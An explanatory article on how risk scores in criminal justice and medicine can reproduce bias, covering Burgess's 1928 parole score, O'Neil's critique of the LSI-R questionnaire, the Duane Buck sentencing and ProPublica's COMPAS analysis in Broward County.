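# Risk scores in health care and criminal justice: how they can reproduce existing bias

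## How a risk score is built and where bias can enter

A risk score is a number, computed from recorded facts about a person, that estimates how likely or how large some future outcome is. Hospitals use risk scores to find patients who may be developing a dangerous infection or who need extra care. Judges, parole boards and probation officers use them when deciding whom to detain, release or watch closely. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2019 estimate that more than 60 per cent of the US population lives in places where courts consult such a tool before trial. Critics say these scores carry past discrimination into new decisions while looking neutral and exact, a criticism that Cathy O'Neil's book *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016) made widely known. Judging this criticism requires knowing how a score is built, because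 people make choices at every step and any choice can introduce bias.

### From past cases to a decision

The builders of a risk score first choose a label, which is the recorded outcome they want to predict, such as a new arrest within two years or a diagnosis of sepsis. They collect past cases for which they know both the label and the inputs, which are facts recorded before the outcome, such as age or number of convictions. They then give each input a weight based on how strongly it was associated with the outcome in those cases. They also set a threshold above which a person counts as high risk. An institution then bases a decision on that classification, such as sending a nurse to visit or refusing parole.

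The sociologist Ernest Burgess went through these steps in 1928 to make the first score that a parole system adopted. Burgess took violation of parole as the label and collected the records of 3,000 men released from three Illinois prisons. The inputs he examined included the offence, the man's work record, his father's nationality and his "social type", with categories such as hobo, gangster and ne'er-do-well, as Harcourt recounts in *From the Ne'er-do-well to the Criminal History Category* (2003). A man got one point for each of 21 factors on which his chances looked better than average. Schuessler, reviewing parole prediction in the 1950s, reprinted the resulting table. Of the 68 men with 16 points or more, 1.5 per cent had violated parole. The rate was 34.1 per cent among men with ten points and 76 per cent among the 25 men with four or fewer. (The groups add up to 1,000 men, not 3,000,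 and their overall rate matches the one for the prison at Joliet, so the table probably covers that prison alone.)

Burgess gave every factor the same weight. Regression, the standard method for fitting weights, derives them from the past cases instead. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, studied 25,918 felony arrests in a large US county, where the weights linking age and earlier arrests to later arrests came out close to these:

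z = −1 − (age ÷ 100) + (earlier arrests ÷ 2)

probability of a new arrest = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

For a 30-year-old with no earlier arrests, z is −1.3 and the probability is 21 per cent. Two earlier arrests raise z to −0.3 and the probability to 43 per cent. A points questionnaire works in much the same way, but uses whole numbers that a clerk can add up. A machine-learning model may have millions of weights and use X-ray pixels as inputs, but its builders still need a label, past cases, a fitting procedure and a rule for acting on the result.

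That last rule does not follow from the data. Burgess wrote that a man with even odds of violating parole need not stay in prison for his maximum term, since the board could release him under closer supervision. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, make the same point about defendants awaiting trial. A court could respond to a high score with text-message reminders of court dates or help with transport instead of detention.

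### Why courts and clinics turned to scores

Illinois had practical reasons to want a parole formula. Its officials were overloaded, and a formula could not be bribed. In the mid-1920s they were responsible for more than 7,000 prisoners. Harcourt describes interviews of two or three minutes and files so disordered that a researcher could need days to read one. In 1926 escaping inmates killed a deputy warden, and police who searched the office found letters showing that he and other officials had been selling parole for cash and political favours (Stevenson and Cox, 2026, *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice*). The governor appointed a commission to propose reforms, Burgess wrote his score for its report, and the parole board began using it in 1932–33.

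Burgess, who created the first risk score in use, belonged to the American Eugenics Society. Stevenson and Cox report that in his private notes he sorted neighbourhoods into categories that included "negro neighborhoods". His score therefore already contained race, through an input that was nominally about neighbourhood. Stevenson and Cox do not think these origins discredit today's tools, and they accept that relying on a judge's intuition alone to make predictions may be no less troubling.

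Accuracy was the more durable argument for scores. Three prison psychiatrists had also forecast how Burgess's parolees would do. They were slightly better than the tally at predicting success but much worse at predicting failure, and they left many cases undecided, according to *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996). In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl gathered about 20 studies comparing clinical prediction, in which an expert weighs the facts mentally, with statistical prediction by formula. After a later correction to one study, the formula did at least as well as the experts in all of them. In one of the medical comparisons, a scale combining 30 ratings of schizophrenic patients before electroshock therapy correctly identified 90 per cent of those who went into remission, while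 the psychiatric staff identified 52 per cent.

By 1996 Grove and Meehl had counted 136 studies comparing formulas with expert judgment. The formula was clearly more accurate in 64 (60 per cent correct against 50, for instance), the two were about equally accurate in another 64, and the expert was more accurate in 8. Anyone who objects to a score therefore has to compare it with the human judgment it would replace. But these studies measured overall accuracy in predicting the recorded outcome. A formula could be more accurate in every study and still make most of its mistakes about one group, or predict a record that was itself distorted.

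States were slow to adopt statistical prediction in parole decisions. As of 1961, only Illinois and one other state used it, and the Bureau of Justice Assistance's *History of Risk Assessment* dates its wider spread to the 1970s and 1980s. By then, many reformers believed that the discretion of judges and prosecutors masked racial discrimination, and they hoped that fixed rules would limit it. Scores also came to use fewer inputs. The federal parole commission's Salient Factor Score used seven, most of them about earlier offending, and California's first score used four, including race.

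### Counting a score's mistakes

In an invented example, a court scores 100 people, 50 from group A and 50 from group B, releases them all, and checks two years later which of them the police have rearrested.

| | Arrested again | Not arrested again | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, high risk | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| Group A, low risk | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Group B, high risk | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Group B, low risk | 8 | 32 | 40 |
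| Everyone, high risk | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| Everyone, low risk | 12 | 48 | 60 |
| Everyone | 36 | 64 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of a group in which the outcome occurs (36 of 100, or 36 per cent). The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome who were marked high risk (16 of 64, or 25 per cent). The false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome who were marked low risk (12 of 36, or 33 per cent). The positive predictive value is the share of people marked high risk who went on to have the outcome (24 of 40, or 60 per cent).

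The false positive rate is different from the share of high-risk marks that turn out wrong, though the two are easy to confuse. The same 16 people make up 25 per cent of everyone who did not reoffend, which is the false positive rate, and 40 per cent of everyone marked high risk. Mitchell and colleagues connect the difference to a person's position. A defendant who will not reoffend has an interest in the false positive rate. A judge, who knows the score but not whether the defendant will reoffend, can only ask how often a high score proves right.

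A score is calibrated if people with the same score have the outcome equally often, whatever their group. The invented score is calibrated because the rate among high-risk people is 60 per cent in both group A (18 ÷ 30) and group B (6 ÷ 10), and the rate among low-risk people is 20 per cent in both. But its false positive rate is 43 per cent in group A (12 ÷ 28) and 11 per cent in group B (4 ÷ 36), because measures of fairness can conflict when base rates differ.

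### Four places where bias can enter

Bias can enter through the label, when builders use a stand-in for the outcome they care about (arrest for crime, medical spending for illness) and the stand-in is less accurate for one group than for another. It can enter through the inputs, when a recorded fact, such as a person's earlier arrests, partly reflects how officials have treated that person's group. It can enter through who is in the records, because earlier decisions determine whose outcomes could be observed. It can also enter through the way an institution uses the score, when the threshold or the resulting penalty harms one group more than another.

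Label bias, a problem with the label itself, is hard to detect with standard validation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which divides the sources of bias more finely into nine, points out that such validation tests how well a model predicts the stand-in, so it cannot reveal that the stand-in measures the wrong thing.

The gaps in the records are rarely random. A defendant detained before trial cannot be arrested again, so builders usually train a pretrial score on the people whom judges released. Judges may have released no defendants of some kinds, and builders must then, as Mitchell and colleagues explain, either extrapolate from other people or assume that everyone detained would have offended. Medical records have similar gaps. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) examines models that predict heart attacks and related emergencies from an electrocardiogram,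 where a confirmed diagnosis exists only for patients whom doctors chose to test. A patient with a normal trace may be tested only because something else, perhaps the symptoms, worried the doctor. Among tested patients, a normal trace can therefore go along with higher risk, and a model will learn that pattern even though it does not hold for untested patients.

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, compared these faults by deliberately damaging the training data in seven data sets. Removing the disadvantaged group from training altogether made surprisingly little difference in most of them, while corrupting the labels had a much larger effect. In a set of chest X-rays, the model initially identified sick men and sick women at rates 1 percentage point apart. The gap rose to 9 points when the researchers relabelled a fifth of the sick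 women as healthy, and to 48 points when they relabelled all of them. The experiment is good evidence that adding more people from a neglected group will not repair bad labels. It is weaker evidence about records with the selective gaps that judges and doctors leave, because removing people from a group does not reproduce those gaps.

### Why deleting race is not enough

Leaving race out of the inputs guarantees that two people who are alike on everything else get the same score, but the remaining inputs may include proxy variables, which carry information about the missing trait. For example, a person's neighbourhood can help predict their race. Ceccon and colleagues measured how well the other inputs predicted a protected trait, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Chest X-rays predicted a patient's sex almost perfectly, at 0.998. Records of defendants scored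 with COMPAS, a commercial tool used in US courts, predicted race much less well, at 0.69.

Where proxies were strong, corrupted labels hurt mainly the disadvantaged group, but in the COMPAS data they hurt both groups, so the gap between them hardly changed. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) argues that any model trained for accuracy on a biased label will treat traits that correlate with being Black as signs of risk, and will end up more biased than its training data. This mechanism is real, but Ceccon and colleagues' results suggest that its strength varies a good deal with the proxies available.

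Even an input that improves the prediction of the label can make a score worse. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues imagine two people with the same arrest record, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. If police there catch a larger share of offences, that person has probably committed fewer offences than the other. Yet that person is also more likely to be arrested in future, so a model trained on arrests raises their score when it should lower it. The researchers prove that if the input enters the model linearly, builders should drop it when its correlations with the label and with the true outcome have opposite signs, holding the other inputs fixed. Nobody observes true offending, so the researchers had to simulate it, and a builder who applies the rule has to make assumptions about it.

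### Three separate complaints

A person who calls a score biased may mean that it is inaccurate, that it is less accurate for one group, or that it accurately predicts an outcome that is itself unjust. Each complaint needs different evidence, and answering one does not resolve the others.

A risk score can serve all patients badly, not only those of one race or sex. In an outside evaluation that Liu and colleagues cite, the Epic Sepsis Model, a warning system widely used in US hospitals, missed 67 per cent of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18 per cent of all patients.

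Showing that a score is less accurate for one group requires splitting the results by group. The invented score above was right for 72 of 100 people overall, but for 68 per cent of group A (34 of 50) and 76 per cent of group B (38 of 50). This comparison is only as reliable as the label. If police arrest members of one group more readily for the same conduct, some predictions that appear correct for that group only match errors in the record.

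More accurate data would not resolve the objection that risk scores lead to unjust outcomes. Mitchell and colleagues distinguish statistical bias, a mismatch between the data and the world, from societal bias, which remains even when the data correctly describe an objectionable world. Stevenson and Cox give the example of a starving person left alone with someone else's sandwich. A prediction that the person will steal it would be accurate, but the sensible response would be to feed them. Likewise, a defendant who missed court for lack of transport or childcare may in fact be likely to miss it again. Even if that prediction is correct, the court still has to choose between paying for the bus and ordering detention.

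## Cathy O'Neil's argument and the LSI-R prison questionnaire

Cathy O'Neil taught mathematics at Barnard College, worked for a hedge fund during the 2008 financial crash and later became a data scientist. In *Weapons of Math Destruction*, O'Neil (2016) argues that many of the models that now rate teachers, borrowers, job applicants and prisoners contain the prejudices of the people who built them, and that the mathematics makes those prejudices hard to see. Her first example from the prison system is a questionnaire, the Level of Service Inventory-Revised (LSI-R). The evidence is much stronger for some steps of her argument about the LSI-R than for others.

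### Opacity, scale and damage

O'Neil identifies harmful models by three features: opacity, scale and damage. A model is opaque if the people it rates cannot see how it turns facts about them into a score. It has scale if it reaches, or could soon reach, so many people that its scores work almost like law. It does damage if it works against the interests of the people it rates. She still counts a model as damaging if it helps some of them but many others suffer. Damage is the hardest of the three to show, because it depends on what would have happened to the same people without the model.

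O'Neil's example of a healthy model is baseball statistics. Anyone can look up the figures, the inputs (balls, strikes, hits) come from the game itself, and statisticians can check their predictions against new results every day. She says little about medicine in this part of the argument. In the introduction she says she will cover cases about college, loans, prison sentences and jobs, and in the first chapter she mentions health only in passing, alongside banking and human resources, as a field where such models were spreading.

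### What the questionnaire asks and who uses the answers

Some of the LSI-R's questions are plainly about offending, such as how many previous convictions the prisoner has and what part drugs or alcohol played in the crime. Others ask about "the first time you were ever involved with the police" and whether friends and relatives have criminal records. According to O'Neil, the answers that best predicted reoffending in the past get the most points, and the total determines whether a prisoner is classed as low, medium or high risk.

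In *Evidence-Based Sentencing and the Scientific Rationalization of Discrimination*, the law professor Starr (2014) describes the LSI-R as leaving more to the assessor's judgment. She quotes the Indiana Supreme Court, which approved the tool for sentencing in 2010, as saying that it requires "subjective evaluations" of such things as family situation, neighbourhood crime, use of spare time and personal attitudes. An assessor's prejudices could therefore affect the ratings that make up the score, a possibility that O'Neil does not raise.

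The LSI-R is a commercial product, and O'Neil admits she does not know its exact weights. Missouri's sentencing score, whose points Starr could list, illustrates how much social circumstances can count. It ran from −8 (poor) to 7 (good). An unemployed defendant who had dropped out of high school scored three points worse than an employed graduate, and a defendant under 22 scored three points worse than one over 45. A previous prison term lowered the score by one point, as did an escape from prison. A jobless 20-year-old dropout with no criminal record could therefore score at most 7 − 6 = 1, which the state called "average". The worst possible criminal history lowered the score by eight points, only two more than being young, unemployed and without a diploma.

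States used LSI-R scores for different purposes. O'Neil writes that Rhode Island prisons used high scores only to pick prisoners for programmes meant to prevent reoffending, while judges in Idaho and Colorado used the scores to guide sentencing. Starr's survey also includes Utah, where judges had to consider the score, and Oklahoma, where in most cases it determined who was eligible for a community sentence. Being wrongly marked high risk could therefore mean taking an unnecessary course in Rhode Island but spending longer in prison in Utah. According to the LSI-R manual, which Starr cites, the tool "was never designed to assist in establishing a just penalty".

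O'Neil's count of 24 states that used the LSI-R as of January 2016 does not reflect this difference. Her list relies mostly on documents from corrections departments and includes Rhode Island. It counts states that used the questionnaire for any purpose, so the number that used it to set sentences was presumably smaller.

### The argument in six premises

Her case against the LSI-R can be reconstructed like this:

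1. The answers partly reflect unequal policing and poverty, not just the prisoner's conduct.
2. A court would not accept such facts as evidence against a defendant.
3. Prisoners cannot contest the score, because the scoring is hidden.
4. A high score leads to a longer sentence.
5. Longer imprisonment makes a person more likely to reoffend.
6. When that person does reoffend, the prediction counts as a success.

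Premises 1 to 3 support the charge that the score is unfair. Premises 4 to 6 describe a feedback loop, in which decisions based on a score help produce the outcomes that later seem to confirm it. These are separate charges, because a score could be unfair without creating a feedback loop.

### Police stops, friends and relatives

O'Neil supports her first premise with figures from the New York Civil Liberties Union. Black and Latino males aged 14 to 24 made up 4.7 per cent of the city's population but 40.6 per cent of the people police stopped and frisked, and more than 90 per cent of those stopped were innocent. The comparison somewhat overstates the racial gap, since police stop young men of any race more often than pensioners or small children. Still, the figures show that many people could truthfully report an early encounter with the police without having done anything wrong.

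Criminal lawyers know that the same record can mean different things for different people. Slobogin (2021), in *Preventive Justice*, repeats an observation by Sandra Mayson, a legal scholar who had practised in New Orleans. A Black defendant with three arrests caused little concern there, but a white defendant with three arrests was "really bad news". A tool that gives both defendants the same points does not account for this difference.

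The question about friends and relatives can widen a gap between groups. *The dangers of evidence-based sentencing* (2014), a guest post on O'Neil's blog mathbabe, put the share of Black men in the United States under some form of correctional control at 1 in 11. If a man knew ten people drawn at random from a group with that rate, the chance that at least one was under such control would be 1 − (10/11)^10, or 61 per cent. In a group with a rate of 1 in 50, it would be 18 per cent. People don't choose friends at random, so these figures don't estimate real answers. They show only that two men who have behaved identically can have very different chances of gaining points.

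O'Neil gives no figures on how LSI-R answers differ by race, so her first premise is plausible but supported only indirectly. Validation studies compare scores with what people later did. They test whether the total score predicts equally well for each group, which is a slightly different question. *The Validity of the Level of Service Inventory-Revised* followed 9,454 people for a year after their release from prison in New Jersey. The score predicted reoffending for every combination of race and gender, but it was poor at telling those who reoffended from those who did not, and it was worst at this for Black men. Both findings can hold because, in a sample of that size, even a weak association can be statistically reliable. Whiteacre (2006), in *Testing the Level of Service Inventory–Revised (LSI-R) for Racial/Ethnic Bias*, found that the tool tended to misclassify African Americans more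 often than white or Hispanic people at a large federal community corrections centre. The types and rates of error varied with the threshold and the outcome being predicted.

These results would be expected if police contact and family records were less informative about Black men's own conduct, but the results do not prove this. The outcome recorded in such studies may itself reflect unequal policing, and a score can distinguish poorly between people for other reasons, such as most of them having similar totals. Knowing which questions lose their predictive power for Black men would be stronger evidence.

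### Poverty as a reason for punishment

O'Neil's second premise is that if a prosecutor mentioned a defendant's brother's criminal record, the defense would object and a serious judge would uphold the objection. Collins (2017), in *Cathy O'Neil's Weapons of Math Destruction*, a review on his own blog, replies that she has misunderstood the court process, because such facts are inadmissible in deciding guilt but central to sentencing, where lawyers produce character references and describe a hard childhood. He is right about the procedure, and the premise is false as O'Neil states it. But defendants usually bring up a hard childhood to obtain leniency, whereas the LSI-R counts some of the same facts, such as a parent's criminal record, as signs of risk.

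Starr had already made a stronger version of the objection, and O'Neil cites her work. Starr objects to lengthening a sentence because of a defendant's poverty, gender, family or neighbourhood, though she does not oppose using data in sentencing. Her main precedent is *Bearden v. Georgia* (1983), about a man who could not pay a fine. Georgia had cited studies linking unemployment to reoffending and argued that losing his job made him a greater risk. The Supreme Court replied that imprisoning him on those grounds would be little more than punishing him for his poverty. Starr argues that a score that adds points for unemployment relies on the reasoning the Court rejected.

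She also doubts that these inputs help much with prediction. In a 1987 study by Joan Petersilia and Susan Turner, chance alone would have predicted 57 per cent of outcomes correctly for convicted felons. Adding factors uncorrelated with race raised the figure to 60 per cent, details of the crime raised it to 67, and criminal history raised it to 70. Adding employment, education, marital status, substance abuse and mental health left it at 70. This is one old study, and a different tool might predict better from the same facts. Still, it suggests that a state could drop the most objectionable inputs while losing little accuracy.

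Defenders of scores reply that all prediction works by comparing a person with similar people. Grove and Meehl, psychologists who compared formulas with expert judgment, asked readers to imagine being forced to play Russian roulette and choosing between a revolver with five bullets and a revolver with one. Nobody would call the odds irrelevant just because they were playing only once. Starr accepts that group averages carry some information, but points out that only the number of bullets matters in roulette, whereas the inputs to a reoffending score leave most of the variation between people unexplained. She also argues that the Constitution requires more than a sound generalisation before a state treats someone worse for being poor or male.

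Slobogin disputes Starr's legal argument. He argues that *Bearden* barred poverty only as the sole justification for imprisonment, and that no risk tool comes close to treating it as one. The same judgment said that a court could consider employment history and financial resources when first setting a punishment. But Slobogin also wants states to leave out inputs that add little predictive weight, and he notes that Virginia dropped employment and marital status from its sentencing score in 2013 for that reason. He and Starr are therefore closer in practice than their legal arguments suggest, though they would still disagree about an input that was both linked to poverty and clearly predictive. Starr wrote in *Sentencing, by the Numbers*, published in The New York Times, that greater accuracy would not justify the loss of fairness. Slobogin thinks that protecting the public and avoiding unnecessary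 imprisonment can justify it.

Some advocates propose a compromise that would let judges use scores only to shorten sentences. The idea is attractive because the United States has so many prisoners. Starr doubts that judges could ignore a high score once they had seen it. Even if they could, the shorter sentences would go mostly to people with jobs, diplomas and stable families. The 20-year-old in the Missouri example would never qualify as low risk, however minor her offence.

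### Does the loop close?

The fourth premise holds in some places. Starr cites a 2007 case in which Maine's highest court upheld a sentence based partly on a high LSI-R score. In a small experiment with fictional cases, she also found that people who saw risk scores gave the riskier defendant more prison time. The premise fails where prisons use the score only to assign programmes. O'Neil herself writes that scores slightly lower the average sentence. High scorers could still get longer sentences if the reductions for low scorers outweighed the increases, but the loop could then affect only some of the people scored.

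The loop depends on the fifth premise. O'Neil argues that a longer sentence could lead to more crime because the prisoner spends more years among other criminals, then returns to a poor neighbourhood with a record that makes it harder to find work. Both reasons are believable, but a long sentence might also deter someone from reoffending or give them time to complete treatment, so only evidence can settle which effect is larger.

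Slobogin cites several studies that support O'Neil. A 2009 review by Daniel Nagin and colleagues found mild signs that imprisonment increases reoffending but judged the research inconclusive. In a 2012 Florida study, people released from prison went on to commit more crime than similar people who had been in community programmes. But the two groups may have differed in ways the study could not measure. Judges tend to imprison the people who worry them most, and they may be responding to things that researchers cannot find in the files, such as the details of the crime or the defendant's manner in court. The prison group could then reoffend more even if prison had no effect.

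Some researchers have avoided this problem by studying courts that assign defendants to judges at random. A defendant who gets a harsh judge receives extra time for reasons unrelated to his own risk, so comparing the people sent to harsh and lenient judges isolates the effect of the sentence. Other researchers have compared defendants who happened to get a more or less capable public defender, or used changes in sentencing law. Starr reports that these studies fairly consistently found that longer sentences reduced later offending on average, which is the opposite of what O'Neil's loop requires, though the benefit shrank and eventually disappeared as sentences grew. Most of the studies followed people for only a short time.

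The Florida study compared prison with no prison, but O'Neil's argument is mainly about longer and shorter terms, so the studies Starr summarizes are more relevant to it. Starr's summary goes up to 2014, and on that evidence the fifth premise is probably wrong as a general claim, though it may be right for young offenders. Starr cites a study by Ilyana Kuziemko in which longer terms deterred older offenders much more than younger ones, and slightly raised reoffending among the younger group. Youth is also one of the inputs that raise many risk scores most, so a judge who follows such a score may be giving longer terms to the offenders they deter least.

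An invented example shows how much the sixth premise depends on the fifth. Suppose a court marks 100 men as high risk, and 50 of them would reoffend after three years in prison. Because of the score, the judge gives them five years. If the extra time raises the number who reoffend to 55, a later validation study will count 55 correct predictions, five of them caused by the longer sentence. If the extra time lowers the number to 45, the same study will count only 45. Using a score can therefore make it look more or less accurate, depending on how extra prison time affects reoffending. Starr sees a related flaw in the research used to build the scores, which follows people who served widely varying sentences but doesn't account for the length of those sentences.

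A weaker loop can arise even if prison does not change a person's behaviour. Past imprisonment is often an input, as in Missouri, so a person whom a score helped send to prison will score worse at the next arrest. Collins accepts this point but notes that human decisions also produce loops of this kind, since a judge can hold a defendant's earlier imprisonment against him without using a score.

Starr draws a different conclusion from the same research, and in some ways it weakens the case for the scores more than O'Neil's does. A judge choosing between three years and five needs to know how much crime the extra two years would prevent. A risk score instead estimates how likely the person is to reoffend. A longer sentence may change the behaviour of the most dangerous defendant least.

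### Compared with whom?

O'Neil concedes that reoffending scores are by many measures an improvement, since they make sentences more consistent, less dependent on a judge's moods and biases, and shorter on average. Shorter sentences also save money, at about $31,000 per prisoner per year. She also gives evidence of bias in human decisions. Citing a University of Maryland study, she reports that prosecutors in Harris County, Texas, were three times more likely to seek the death penalty for African Americans than for white people convicted of the same charges. In the federal system, she writes, Black men's sentences were nearly 20 per cent longer than those of white men for similar crimes.

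Collins's main complaint about the book is that O'Neil does not ask whether the LSI-R does better or worse than that. He finds her persuasive on badly built models, but says she dwells on the errors of algorithms and pays little attention to those of the people they replaced. A prisoner wrongly marked high risk makes a vivid story, while no one notices the prisoner whom a low score helped to release and a tired judge would have kept inside. Collins would compare the alternatives and choose the better one, while remembering that it may still be poor.

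The complaint is fair, but the scores may not beat human judgment as clearly as Collins assumes when he cites "ample evidence" that they do. Only five of Grove and Meehl's 136 comparisons of formulas with experts dealt with criminal reoffending. Starr reviewed all five and judged that none offered meaningful support for the scores courts were then using. Two found no appreciable advantage for the formula, and one that did find an advantage had tested an old tool whose most predictive input sorted men into types such as "floater" and "ne'er-do-well". On bias, Slobogin cites a 2015 study that found no racial bias in release decisions by parole boards that used statistical tools, which is encouraging but does not show that the tools were the reason.

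In conversation, O'Neil seems to have been more sympathetic to repairing scores than she was in print. Collins recalls an EconTalk podcast interview in which O'Neil said, with judges in mind, that the answer to a flawed algorithm is not always to return to the old way of deciding, and that people should improve the algorithms. She later founded O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing, which audits algorithms for clients.

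### The witness in Duane Buck's trial

The third premise, that prisoners cannot contest a hidden score, is part of a broader argument in which O'Neil asks whether statistical tools have removed human bias or "simply camouflaged it with technology". Her example is the sentencing of Duane Buck, a Black man whom a Texas jury convicted of killing his former girlfriend and her friend in 1995. Texas law allowed a death sentence only if the jury found that he would be dangerous in future. At the sentencing hearing in 1997, psychologist Walter Quijano agreed with the prosecutor that being Black "increases the future dangerousness". The jury sentenced Buck to death.

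O'Neil points out that a court reporter wrote those words down, so other people could later read and challenge them. A prisoner with a high LSI-R score has nothing comparable to challenge. He may be able to show that an answer is wrong, for instance that his brother has no criminal record, but he cannot argue that the question deserves fewer points, because he does not know how many it is worth. O'Neil adds that prison officials withheld the questionnaire's purpose so that prisoners would not tailor their answers, although she grants that some prisoners see their scores.

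The contrast between witness and formula is less sharp than O'Neil makes it. Quijano's written report, which the court quoted in *Buck v. Thaler*, gave seven "statistical factors": past crimes, age, sex, race, socioeconomics, employment stability and substance abuse. Without race, the list is close to the inputs of an ordinary risk score. The defence called Quijano, and he had concluded that Buck was unlikely to be dangerous, according to a summary of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Buck v. Davis* (2017). The jury also had his report, which included the words "Race. Black: Increased probability", while it deliberated.

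Correcting the error took 20 years, even though every word was on the record. In 2000 the Texas attorney general found that Quijano had given similar testimony in six other capital cases and called for new hearings in all seven. Six of the men got one, and O'Neil reports that all six were sentenced to death again. Buck did not get a new hearing and was still on death row when her book came out. In February 2017 the Supreme Court ruled in his favour. According to Courthouse News, Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the harm was greater because Quijano appeared as "a medical expert bearing the court's imprimatur". That October, Buck accepted a plea agreement that replaced the death sentence with life imprisonment. According to the Equal Justice Initiative's *Duane Buck Resentenced to Life After Supreme Court Reversed Racially-Biased Death Sentence*, he also had to plead guilty to two counts of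 attempted murder, which added 60 years, and becomes eligible for parole in 2035.

Roberts's remark supports O'Neil's worry about authority. If jurors defer to a psychologist because a judge appointed him, they or a judge may well defer to an official number, which nobody can cross-examine. Slobogin, by contrast, argues that a risk tool is easier to challenge than a judge's private hunch about a Black defendant, because the tool's assumptions can be inspected. Whether he is right depends largely on whether the state publishes the points. Anyone who looked up Missouri's score could see how much unemployment worsened a defendant's score, but the LSI-R's commercial owner does not give the public that information. A secret formula may be no easier to challenge than a hunch, and it looks more scientific.

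O'Neil wrote of the LSI-R that the legal system judges people by what they do, not by who they are. A year later the Supreme Court used almost the same words in Buck's case: "Our law punishes people for what they do, not who they are." Slobogin observes that, taken literally, this principle would bar judges from considering age or gender as well as race. The Court had not gone that far before. In *Barefoot v. Estelle*, it allowed a death sentence based on an expert's prediction of dangerousness from a psychiatric diagnosis.

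## COMPAS in Broward County: ProPublica's findings and the replies

O'Neil lacked figures by race for the LSI-R, but in May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published such figures for a competing product, COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions). *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) concluded that the software was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, which sold the software, analysed the same data and reached the opposite conclusion.

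### How COMPAS produces a score

Tim Brennan, a statistics professor, and Dave Wells, a prison manager, founded Northpointe in 1989, according to *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026). The company, now called equivant, developed COMPAS in the 1990s, starting from the LSI-R. Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018) reported that more than a million people had been assessed with it.

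COMPAS has 137 questions. Officials answer some from criminal records, and the defendant answers the rest. As *Understanding risk with FOTRES?* describes, the questions include whether the defendant's parents ever went to jail and how many of his friends take illegal drugs. Race is not among the questions, but several could act as proxies for it.

The software combines groups of answers into subscales and adds these up. Northpointe's guide for practitioners gives the formula for the violent reoffending score roughly like this, where each w is a weight that the company keeps secret:

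raw score = −(w₁ × age) − (w₂ × age at first arrest) + (w₃ × history of violence) + (w₄ × vocational and educational problems) + (w₅ × history of noncompliance)

COMPAS then converts the raw score to a whole number from 1 to 10 by comparing it with the scores of a local population. A 7 therefore ranks a person against that population and does not mean a 70 per cent chance of arrest. Northpointe labels scores of 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

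### Matching scores to arrests

Broward County, which includes Fort Lauderdale, used COMPAS mainly to decide whom to release before trial. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes ProPublica's test of it. The reporters got the scores of 18,610 people from 2013 and 2014 through a public records request, and kept the 11,757 whom the county had scored before trial. They then searched the court clerk's records for the same names and dates of birth. In a random check of 400 cases, 3.75 per cent of the matches were wrong.

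The label was a new arrest within two years, not counting traffic tickets or arrests for missing a court date. The reporters had 7,214 defendants after removing people whose records they considered too short.

*Machine Bias* opened with two of them. Brisha Borden, a Black 18-year-old with a juvenile record, had briefly taken a child's bicycle and scooter, and COMPAS gave her an 8. Vernon Prater, a white 41-year-old who had served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery, had shoplifted some tools. He got a 3. Two years later Borden had no new charges and Prater was in prison for breaking into a warehouse. The pair show how badly a score can fail, but any imperfect score will produce such pairs, in both racial directions. The evidence about race is in the counts. ProPublica treated medium and high scores alike as predictions of a new arrest:

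| | Low score | Medium or high score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, no new arrest | 990 | 805 | 1,795 |
| Black, new arrest | 532 | 1,369 | 1,901 |
| White, no new arrest | 1,139 | 349 | 1,488 |
| White, new arrest | 461 | 505 | 966 |

ProPublica's main finding was that COMPAS's error rates differed by race. Among people with no new arrest, COMPAS had rated 45 per cent of Black defendants medium or high risk (805 ÷ 1,795), but only 23 per cent of white defendants (349 ÷ 1,488). These are the false positive rates. The false negative rates, the shares of people with a new arrest whom COMPAS had rated low risk, were 28 per cent for Black defendants (532 ÷ 1,901) and 48 per cent for white defendants (461 ÷ 966).

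Northpointe based its defence on the third column. Among defendants with a medium or high score, 63 per cent of Black defendants (1,369 of 2,174) and 59 per cent of white defendants (505 of 854) had a new arrest. This percentage is called the positive predictive value, and by this measure a medium or high score meant nearly the same thing for both groups.

*Machine Bias* also called the score only "somewhat more accurate than a coin flip", because 61 per cent of defendants rated medium or high had a new arrest. This comparison understates the score's accuracy, since about 45 per cent of a group chosen by coin toss would have had a new arrest, the same as among all 7,214 defendants.

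### What each side counted as bias

ProPublica considered a score biased if, among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were more likely to be rated high risk. Northpointe, later renamed Equivant, instead looked for bias in whether the same rating corresponded to different reoffending rates for Black and white defendants. Equivant's *Response to ProPublica* says the reporters chose statistics that ignored base rates of reoffending, which were 51 per cent for Black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants. Both sides' calculations were correct, and researchers soon proved that a score generally cannot meet both standards when base rates differ.

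ProPublica's second argument did try to take base rates into account. The reporters fitted a regression that predicted who got a medium or high score from race, age, sex, earlier crimes, the seriousness of the charge and whether the person was later arrested. Black defendants were 45 per cent more likely to get such a score than white defendants who matched them on the other factors. Under the published coefficients, a white man aged 25 to 45 with a felony charge, no earlier crimes and no later arrest had an 18 per cent chance of a medium or high score, while a Black man of the same age group and record had a 26 per cent chance.

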